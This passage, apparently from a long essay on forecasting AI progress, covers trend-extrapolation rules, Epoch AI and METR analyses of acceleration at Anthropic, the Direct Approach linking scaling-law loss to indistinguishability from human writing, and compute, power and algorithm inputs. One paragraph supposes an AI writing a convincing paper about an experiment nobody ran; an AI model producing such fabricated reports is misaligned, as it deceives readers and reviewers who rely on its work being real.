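Scott Alexander replied to the paper in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of wrongly predicted slowdowns. The World Energy Outlook's solar power forecasts come second. Each edition expected growth in new installations to level off, but the growth continued each year. The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates come third. They kept predicting that the decline would level off, but it continued at the same pace.

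These cases show that knowing a trend must eventually stop is little help in predicting when. Alexander chose them because the predictions were wrong, so they don't show how often people predict a slowdown too early. A fair count would include trends that did flatten, and the post mentions one, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

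The airspeed record closely fits the Pennsylvania paper's theory that progress is a series of S-curves and depends on the next technology arriving in time. When nobody knows whether it will, the paper leaves experts in the field to decide what to assume. Alexander instead thinks the default should be that the trend continues, and he offers a rule for how long.

### The trend-age rule

Alexander calls the rule Lindy's law. Someone who knows nothing about a trend except that it is T years old should expect it to end within a further t years with probability

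t / (T + t).

If the trend in AI began in 2019 and is seven years old, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% after another seven years. (Alexander writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but this is the median. Under the rule the mean is infinite.)

The formula assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Take a trend that will last 18 years. At age 14 it has four years left, which is two sevenths of its age, the same proportion as two years to seven. The remaining time is a smaller fraction of its age only during those last four years, and an observer who arrives at random has a 4/18, or 22%, chance of landing in them. The result is the same for a trend that lasts 5 years or 500, so the rule works on average even if we don't know how long trends last.

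It works only if the moment is random, but people tend to ask whether a trend will end when it has just become impressive or when the latest data points look odd.

The result also depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander suggests 2017 as another possible start, which lowers the chance of the trend ending within two years to 18%. But his rule uses the time since the trend last changed, and there is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024. By that measure, the current trend is about two years old and has a 50% chance of changing within the next two. The rule doesn't predict the direction of the change, so progress could as easily speed up again as slow down.

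Forecasters who know something about what causes a trend should use that knowledge instead of the rule. Under the rule, the yearly risk that a trend will end falls as the trend ages, from about one in seven after seven years to one in fourteen after fourteen. But if a trend depends on ever larger spending, the risk rises over time, because each further step costs more. Compute, money and power all have limits of this kind. If a forecaster knows that developers have already paid for three more years of growth in some essential input, the risk from that input is low for three years and rises steeply afterwards. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best method. For an epidemic, he would use how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. He would apply the rule only to a process that nobody understands.

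### The speed-up of 2024

*METR Time Horizons* points out that the ECI, Epoch AI's index, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, around when time horizons sped up. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. A lasting change of slope like this is called a *structural break*, and a single line through all the data describes neither the old pace nor the new one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a break in the trend by comparing eight curves on four measures. It fits each curve to the results up to some date, checks its predictions for the following six months, then adds the next result and repeats. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the most accurate predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the rest.

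April 2024 is an odd date for a break that reasoning models caused, since o1-preview came out five months later. The jump in level may explain the early date. Suppose an index rises by 7 points a year until September 2024, jumps by 3 points, and then rises by 14 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one 3 / (14 − 7) = 0.43 years before the jump, in April. A method that fits a bend but no jump will therefore tend to date the change too early.

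A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can train on the results. Forecasters have no good reason to assume the same acceleration for legal advice or short stories.

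The comparison can't settle whether progress will flatten, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling, and six of them can rise only at a constant or increasing rate. Several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the pair of lines, yet they imply very different future growth. One of them, the hyperbola, becomes infinite on a particular date.

### A temporary boost?

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace will not last. It attributes that pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers strengthen the behaviour that succeeds. Reasoning models depend on this method, which at first used little of the training computation. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the training budget, a developer can increase it fiftyfold by giving it half the budget, but can do this only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total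 budget.

The post therefore expects the doubling time to return from about 3.5 months to seven months in 2026 or 2027. The gains made in the meantime would remain. Two years at the faster pace produce 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, so horizons would still be about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, which is a two-year head start. A forecaster can use the recent slope for a threshold just ahead. But for one ten doublings away, staying at 3.5 months instead of returning to seven would bring the date forward by almost three years.

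The post and the Pennsylvania paper both treat reasoning as a temporary boost, but the paper predicts a plateau afterwards, while the post predicts that horizons will keep growing more than threefold a year. METR's figure of 3.6 months, published in November 2026, shows no sign of either. However, an average over a long period would barely change if a slowdown had begun only a few months ago, and the post's deadline is the end of 2027.

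### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence for a further speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. A team from METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In an assessment published on 5 November, the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

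The team would not be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. This range is a judgement and is wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the benchmark estimate of 1.9. A gap that would take 24 months to close at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 at twice and 8 at three times.

The choice of analysis affects the estimate about as much as noise does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. All of these figures are above 1, but a forecaster predicting the best AI from any company has more reason to use 1.4 than 1.9.

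A series that combines several companies can also speed up without any of them doing so. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Similarly, the slope of a frontier series rises when a faster-improving developer overtakes a slower one, even if each keeps improving at its previous rate.

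The forecast also depends on whether Anthropic's progress shifted to a lasting faster pace or jumped once. The blogger Zvi notes that the public models alone would fit a one-off jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. A jump worth one year of progress, added to a normal year, looks like a doubling of the pace. If it was only a jump, a forecaster should expect one normal year's worth of progress the following year, rather than two. Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the jump, but data on those models are the hardest for outsiders to check.

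### How much of it is due to AI

If AI itself caused the speed-up, better models could lead to still faster progress, and the trend would curve upward. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

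Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the 80%. Researchers need computation for their experiments as well as for training the final model, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

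where labour includes the work of both people and AI. If compute stays the same, labour has to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace. If labour and compute grow together, doubling both is enough, and labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. AI is only part of that labour, and Tadepalli arrives at a share below 50%.

The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on them. The same formula also gives a reason to doubt the employees' answers, because it implies that if research labour had become 12 times as productive, progress would have sped up 3.9-fold even without extra compute.

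The two percentages partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase is an indirect effect of AI, and without AI much of the speed-up would not have happened. But a company can't keep increasing its experiments beyond what it can pay for, so Tadepalli's division is more useful for judging whether the faster pace can last. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

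Outsiders can't resolve the dispute because Anthropic redacted so much, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. He agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it hard to say by how much.

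Members of METR's team also disagreed with one another, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The assessment is more credible because METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates (though they give it access and free use of their models) and because its staff had not expected a large acceleration.

A company's public figures may lag behind its actual progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

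### How many new results it takes

A single surprising model is not enough to show that a trend has changed. A change is more credible if it appears on several measures built from different tasks and at more than one success rate, and if it has a cause that the forecaster can name without looking at the graph. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon had jumped, even though both figures come from the same test runs. They suspected that noise had inflated the 50% estimate, and one reported that some METR staff thought so too.

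The number of results needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose the doubling time is four months, a new frontier model appears every two months, and results typically scatter around the line by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, a forecaster needs this many new models:

| New doubling time | If the old line is known exactly | If the old line comes from 12 models |
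|---|---|---|
| 2 months, or growth stops | 3 models (6 months) | 4 models (8 months) |
| 8 months | 5 models (10 months) | 7 models (14 months) |
| 3 months or 6 months | 6 models (12 months) | 12 models (24 months) |

These figures are minimums because they assume that the forecaster knows when the change happened and that the errors are independent. Searching for the most likely date of a break raises them, and so do errors that affect all new models alike. The one-off jumps that Epoch AI found would complicate the test further, because a jump followed by the old slope looks like faster growth over the first few models.

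Waiting for a change in trend to become statistically significant can lead to large forecast errors. If the doubling time has gone from four months to eight, the old trend line is too high by a factor of 3.4 after the 14 months in the table. A forecaster can respond earlier by adjusting the probability given to each trend line instead of choosing between them.

Suppose the forecaster gives such a slowdown a 20% chance, and the next three models come in 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 doublings below the old line, exactly as expected if growth has slowed. These results are about 5.8 times as likely if growth has slowed as if it hasn't, which raises the chance of a slowdown to 59%. After six months, the forecaster can therefore give the slower line more than half the weight in the forecast, though a slowdown isn't proven. The results are weaker evidence if the three models share a measurement error, for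 instance because testers have just added harder tasks.

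## Predicting from training compute instead of the calendar

A trend line against release dates combines the effects of everything that makes models better. If scores rise because developers use five times as much training compute each year, the trend will hold only while compute keeps growing at that rate. A forecaster can instead plot results against compute, read off how much compute the human level would take, and then estimate when a developer will have that much. If growth in compute slows from fivefold to twofold a year, each tenfold increase takes 3.3 years instead of 1.4. That slowdown bends the trend against release dates but leaves the trend against compute unchanged, so the forecaster only has to redo the conversion to dates.

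Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* calls the availability of compute the most important factor in AI progress and says performance on broad measures should be fairly predictable, at least over short periods. Predicting from compute requires a second forecast, of compute itself. The data are also worse, because many developers don't publish how much compute they use. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, so old and new models lie on different trend lines unless the forecaster corrects for this.

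### A scaling law for prediction error

The Direct Approach, described in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), uses training compute to forecast when AI output will be indistinguishable from human work. It starts from how language models learn. During training, a model is given human text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats per token.

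In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D the number of training tokens. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss that comes from limited data. More training can shrink both, so together they make up the reducible loss, L − E. DeepMind's model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens for each of them, or 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.08 + 0.16, or about 0.25 nats per token.

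Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For any budget C there is a best split between size and data, and with that split the reducible loss falls in proportion to C raised to the power αβ/(α + β), which is 0.154. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, works out the constant:

L − E = 1070 / C^0.154

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times, the compute. At fivefold growth a year, that is 2.8 years.

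### How much evidence a token carries

The loss connects to indistinguishability through a result from information theory. Let P_H(x) and P_A(x) again be the probabilities that a human and the AI would produce x. The AI's average loss on human text is the sum of two parts:

L = H + Σ P_H(x) log(P_H(x) / P_A(x))

H is the entropy of human text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured here per token. If E equals H, the reducible loss is the KL divergence.

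The logarithm inside that sum is also the evidence that a token gives to an ideal judge, who knows both distributions. By Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the odds by P_H/P_A at every token, so the logarithms add up. A token that is twice as likely to come from the AI moves the log odds by 0.69 towards "AI". Individual tokens can mislead, but on average the evidence points to the true source, at a rate equal to the KL divergence. Starting from even odds, the ideal judge needs about

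n = ln(odds) / (L − E)

tokens. At a reducible loss of 0.1 nats, the odds grow by a factor of about 1.105 per token, and reaching 10 to 1 takes 2.30 / 0.1 = 23 tokens, or about 20 words. Odds of 99 to 1 take 46 tokens. Because the loss is in the denominator, halving it doubles the length of text that passes undetected, and so does multiplying compute by 90.

(The formula is slightly too high. One time in eleven, the judge reaches odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong source, and allowing for this lowers the average to about 19 tokens.)

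Training measures how well the model predicts human text, so the reducible loss is the evidence in *human* text that a human wrote it. For the AI's text, the judge's evidence is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which the training loss doesn't measure. Liu treats the two as equal, which is a fair approximation when the sources are close. But a model that occasionally writes something no person would write may have a low loss and still be easy to catch.

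### Human judges and k-performance

No human judge knows the exact probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people move in the same direction as the ideal judge but more slowly, by a constant *slowdown factor* s:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(evidence ratio) / s

A judge with a slowdown factor of 10 needs ten times as many tokens, which is 230 instead of 23 in the example. A judge with a factor of 50 needs about 1,150.

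A model's *k-performance* is the average amount of its output that a given judge needs to reliably distinguish it from human work. In the report's example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a chess program. Most games end before then, so the program is hard to tell from a grandmaster in any single game. Barnett and Besiroglu infer that it probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, or better.

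### From scientific papers to a date

Barnett and Besiroglu want to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They think AI would be transformative if it could write scientific papers indistinguishable from human ones, because automated research would speed up economic growth. The average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long.

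Neither the required k-performance nor the slowdown factor comes from measurements. Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch AI's staff and averaged the answers:

| | 15th percentile | Middle | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required k-performance | 3,129 tokens | about 21,000 tokens | 141,714 tokens |
| Slowdown factor | 9.85 | about 53 | 289 |

With the middle values and odds of 10 to 1, the reducible loss has to fall to 53 × 2.30 / 21,000 = 0.0058 nats per token. Under Liu's version of the scaling law, reaching that loss takes about 2 × 10³⁴ operations, a billion times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. At 2023 prices of about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, the training run would cost more than 400 years of world economic output.

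Cheaper chips and better algorithms make the figure less absurd. If compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-4's training in 2022, a billionfold increase takes until 2035. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.5 a year. Together, these make *effective compute* grow 17.5-fold a year, which moves the date to around the end of 2029.

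Epoch AI turned the method into a simulation that repeatedly draws all the uncertain inputs at random. It gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90% chance by 2084. Other versions had medians of 2036 and 2033. Epoch AI describes these results as illustrations of what extrapolation implies, not as their authors' overall view.

Because the method gives an upper limit on the compute needed, Epoch AI also moved the simulation's estimates towards 10²⁵ operations, leaving 5/7 of the original distance between the exponents. This reduces 2 × 10³⁴ to about 4 × 10³¹, a roughly 450-fold drop that equals almost four years of growth at fivefold a year. A downward correction makes sense, but its size is a judgement.

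### How far the date moves

Several groups have varied the inputs. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* changed the assumptions about judges and tried a new estimate of the scaling law. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced the inputs for spending and algorithms with predictions from a 2022 tournament of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

| Change | Median before | Median after | Source |
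|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor probably between 5 and 100, not 6.6 and 433 | 2033 | 2039 | Convergence Analysis |
| Slowdown factor probably between 2 and 5 | 2033 | 2076 | Convergence Analysis |
| AI has to pass over ten times as much text | 2033 | 2057 | Convergence Analysis |
| New estimate of the scaling law | 2054 | 2044 | Convergence Analysis |
| Experts' predictions for spending and algorithms | 2036 | 2052 | Hadshar |
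| Superforecasters' predictions for the same | 2036 | 2065 | Hadshar |

The starting medians differ because the tests used different versions of the model. The sizes of the shifts are more informative than the dates, and most shifts exceed ten years.

If the judges are better, the forecast date is later, because the AI has to imitate people more closely to fool them. The effect is large because even a small reduction in loss takes much more compute. If the slowdown factor is 10 instead of 53, the AI needs about 50,000 times as much compute, which takes almost seven more years to reach if compute grows fivefold a year.

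### What is known about the slowdown factor

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that could replace the guess. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure of its source, with rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. Comparing their stopping points with those of an ideal judge would give the factor. The experiment would also show whether the factor is the same for different kinds of text, as the method assumes.

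Liu finds that experiment hard to carry out, because nobody can calculate the exact probability that a human would write a given sentence. He suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities can be calculated.

He also roughly estimates the slowdown factor from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading, by his count, 30 to 50 tokens. That is 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token, while an ideal judge of GPT-4 should get 0.14, which puts the factor between 5 and 14. However, the game used several AI models, and developers had trained them to chat, not just to predict text. If that training made their writing less human than the scaling law implies, an ideal judge would have done even better, and the true factor is higher.

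The study by Russell and colleagues allows another rough check. Individually, its frequent users of language models were right about 91% of the time, or odds of 10 to 1, on articles of under 1,000 words. If GPT-4o's text was about as close to human text as the law implies for GPT-4, an ideal judge would have needed about 16 tokens to reach those odds. The users' slowdown factor was then at most about 70, and lower if they made up their minds before the end of an article. Both estimates are crude, but they suggest that the upper part of Epoch AI's range, up to 289 and beyond, is too high for experienced judges.

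Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* questions whether a constant factor describes people at all, since judges who noticed that they were too cautious could correct for it. Sempere suspects that people also misread evidence, counting some of it towards the wrong source. This matters for long texts because a judge who is only slow eventually reaches the right answer, while one who systematically mistakes a sign of AI writing for a sign of humanity becomes more wrong with every page. Many of Jones and Bergen's interrogators may have made this mistake with GPT-4.5.

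### Is E really the entropy of human text?

A commenter on Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), the blog post that introduced the method, objects that E is only the loss that one type of model would reach with unlimited size and data. Barnett agrees. A flexible enough model should approach the true entropy, he replies, but he has reason to think the models behind the law would not, partly because they can use only a limited stretch of text as context.

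The forecast would fail if E were even slightly above the true entropy. If E is 0.05 nats too high, an ideal judge needs only 46 tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1, however much compute developers use, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 needs about 2,400. No model that follows the law could then pass as human for the length of a scientific paper.

Measuring E precisely enough is very difficult. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a published chart, refitted the law, and got E = 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference of 0.13 nats is more than twenty times the reducible loss of 0.0058 that the AI has to reach. With their new exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, halving the reducible loss takes about 47 times the compute instead of 90 times. According to Convergence Analysis, the original fit's reported precision would have required about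 600,000 data points, and the fit didn't match the ratio of data to parameters that DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

Other estimates of the entropy of English don't settle the matter. Liu converts Hoffmann and colleagues' 1.69 nats per token into 0.54 bits per character. Most other estimates, from guessing games and file compression, are around 0.8 or higher, but nearly all of those are upper limits, so they are compatible with 0.54.

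Another problem is that the law comes from internet text, while the forecast is about scientific papers. Barnett says in the post that he wouldn't put too much trust in this particular law. Better data on how models learn scientific writing would help, but the required precision would remain a problem.

### Rare mistakes in long texts

The method assumes that evidence accumulates at a steady average rate. Sempere points out that a model's output could be nearly perfect except for an occasional obvious mistake, like the badly drawn hands in early AI images. Suppose an AI makes a certain mistake once every 1,000 tokens on average, and human writers make it a thousand times less often. By the formula, an ideal judge needs about 390 tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1, but the judge actually has to wait for a mistake, which takes 1,000 tokens on average.

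In that case the AI does better than the formula predicts, but long texts can also make it do worse. Forgetting a plot line affects only a few tokens, so it hardly changes the average loss, but it may be enough for a reader to identify the AI. Models trained mostly on shorter passages could therefore have a low loss and still fail over the length of a book. Sempere similarly questions whether the statistics of existing text apply to papers that report new discoveries.

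### Good work doesn't have to look human

The method assumes that AI work is as good as human work if the two can't be told apart, but AI work can also be good and still be easy to recognise. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a program that plays Go very well but not like a human. They therefore present the result as an upper limit on the compute needed for competence. Sempere finds the approach elegant but thinks they should have stressed this more, and describes the result as a forecast of an upper limit if scaling laws continue to hold.

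Barnett writes that even a correct upper limit could be so far above the real requirement that the method is "fairly useless". He considers it most likely that the Direct Approach will turn out useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he thinks the existing models are probably worse. One of those models, Ajeya Cotra's, bases its estimates on biology and spreads the compute requirement over 20 orders of magnitude.

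An AI that chooses moves as well as a grandmaster can play chess at that level, but writing papers as well as a human is weaker evidence that it can do research, also because a paper only reports work done elsewhere. An AI could convincingly describe an experiment that nobody ran, and a judge who only reads the text couldn't tell. Barnett answers in the post that good papers that aren't fraudulent presumably come from a process that includes good research, but only a judge who checks the results can establish that a paper isn't fraudulent.

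Forecasters can at least test the method on easier tasks. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest calculating the compute limit for noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing it with the compute that programs needed to master them. If the limit turned out to be a million times too high for all three, a forecaster could lower the figure for scientific papers accordingly, and that adjustment would be better justified than the fraction 5/7.

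### Models that no longer aim to imitate

The scaling law describes models that only learn to predict text. Developers now also use large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards success whether or not a model's answers read like a person's. This training can improve a model's work while making its text less like human writing, so its loss on human text no longer measures how good the model is.

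Compute for the two kinds of training isn't interchangeable either. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, each token of ordinary text can give a model at most about 16 bits of information, while a pass-or-fail mark gives at most one bit, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens. That bit may be more useful for doing the task, but a forecaster can't simply add all the compute together and apply the 2022 law, because the law doesn't describe that total.

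The effect of reinforcement learning on the forecast depends on the threshold. The upper limit still holds for competence, since reinforcement learning only adds faster routes to good work. It no longer holds for indistinguishability, because a developer could have more than enough compute and still sell a model whose output experienced readers immediately recognise as AI-written.

Imitation may then depend more on whether anyone tries to achieve it. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on individual authors, the detector Pangram missed nearly all of its passages, and the extra training took only a tiny fraction of the original compute. Pangram is an imperfect measure and the passages were short, so this doesn't show that the reducible loss fell to almost nothing. But a forecast from compute alone would not have predicted the change.

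### Money, chips, power and algorithms

The forecaster has to predict when developers will meet the compute requirement, whatever it is. Epoch AI's simulation multiplies spending on the largest training run by the number of operations a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms.

**Spending** has been the most important of these. Hadshar found that it explained more of the difference between Epoch AI's dates and the tournament's than any other input, with algorithmic progress close behind. At the time, Epoch AI expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, based on past growth. The superforecasters expected 6% to 11%, and their $35 million estimate for the largest training run was already too low if GPT-4 cost about $50 million. They evidently disagreed with more than the model's inputs, since the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their numbers, but they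 gave 3.75% when asked directly, using a definition based on economic growth.

Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, so Epoch AI caps the cost of a single training run at a share of world output, with a middle value of about 0.14%, or $165 billion. If spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and triples every year, it reaches that cap in 2030. After that, it can grow only as fast as the world economy, at about 2% a year, so the forecast depends almost entirely on chips and algorithms. This is one reason the simulation's dates have such a long tail. Most of the simulation runs that succeed do so before spending growth slows, and the others can take many decades.

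**Power** physically limits the compute of a training run, which equals the power supply multiplied by the run's length and by the operations the chips perform per joule. Suppose chips perform 5 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule. A one-gigawatt data centre running for 100 days then delivers about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, and a run of 2 × 10³⁴ operations would need about five million such data centres. If compute grows fivefold a year and chips become 40% more efficient each year, power has to grow 3.6-fold a year for runs of the same length. A developer using 1 gigawatt would then need about 160 gigawatts four years later. Construction becomes an obstacle well before that, and Whitfill and colleagues cite an analysis in which Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI predict slower growth because of increasing lead times.

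Algorithmic progress is the hardest input to measure. Epoch AI started from image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and adjusted that rate for the difference in subject. It also assumed that the total gain would eventually reach a limit, with a middle value of about 160,000-fold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a gain of 3.5-fold a year for time horizons, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving the reducible loss would take two years at the lower end of that interval and less than a year at the upper end.

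Liu's essay leaves out these improvements. He assumes a slowdown factor of 10, calculates that a model able to pass as human for a whole paper would cost 200 years of world output, and concludes that the first human-level AI won't be a scaled-up GPT. Such a model would need two billion times GPT-4's compute. That is out of reach with today's chips and algorithms, but effective compute growing 17.5-fold a year would reach it in seven and a half years. The forecast therefore depends on whether such growth could last that long.

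### What a slowdown in compute would do

The simulation treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it isn't, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute available for experiments. Since both compute and time horizons had grown at a steady pace from 2019 to 2025, they derive a simple rule:

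future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

All growth rates here are measured on a log scale. If training compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and a capability doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months. A trend based only on calendar time can't predict this slowdown, and a model in which algorithms improve independently of compute would predict a smaller one.

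To check the rule, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose roughly linearly with compute on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families and all benchmarks explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced size and data. The slope is about 0.45, so if algorithms stay the same, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

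They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecast, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at about the old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On this projection, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

Higher thresholds are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, a threshold two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. At GPT-5's ratio, the 80% horizon is about 2.5 doublings behind the 50% horizon, which adds another year and a half to the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues built the flattening in the test data into the forecast, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from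 two years to seven.

The model treats compute as the only bottleneck in research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of horizons by about 45%. But the model assumes that AI researchers could not keep progress going without more compute, so a forecaster who expects AI to do most of the research should expect shorter delays than the model predicts.

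Recent progress also casts doubt on the rule. Whitfill and colleagues used a doubling time of seven months, and METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. Under their rule, compute should have grown about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic. The rule could still hold if compute for experiments grew much faster, as Tadepalli suspects. If METR is right that AI assistance explains most of the speed-up, compute growth can slow without slowing progress by the same proportion, and the delays above are too long.

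## Checking whether benchmark scores carry over to real work

Forecasters extend trends in test scores, plotted against either dates or compute. If models do better on tests than on comparable paid work, the trend line reaches the human level before AI matches people in their jobs.

### Why test scores can be too high

Benchmark designers need to score thousands of attempts cheaply, so most benchmark tasks have answers that a program can check. AI developers can use the same kind of program for reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Benchmarks therefore tend to measure the skills that training improves most. Avoiding this is hard because a test designer would have to build automatically scored tasks that are more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

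METR has listed several ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes the list. A program scores every task, the model never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, few tasks limit its resources, and very few punish a mistake. The last difference can greatly affect success rates. If a model gets a task right 70% of the time and can check whether it succeeded, three independent attempts raise its success rate to 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%. A model sending a client a quotation has no such check and no second attempt, so its success rate stays at 70%.

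Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, that their goals change during a project, and that they may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. A benchmark prompt specifies the task, the goal and the standard for success in advance. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the prompts were shortened, which suggests that specifying these things makes tasks easier for AI.

People may also take longer in tests than in real work, because those METR timed were new to each task. An employee who has worked on the same software for three years may need a tenth of the time. Compared with that employee, the same model completing the same "three-hour task" would be doing 18 minutes of human work.

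Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks in their time-horizon study on 16 kinds of messiness, such as irreversible mistakes and unclear measures of success. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This suggests that a benchmark can misstate how well models do real work and still show roughly how fast they are improving at it. However, even the messy tasks were scored automatically, so the finding may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

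### When people judge the results

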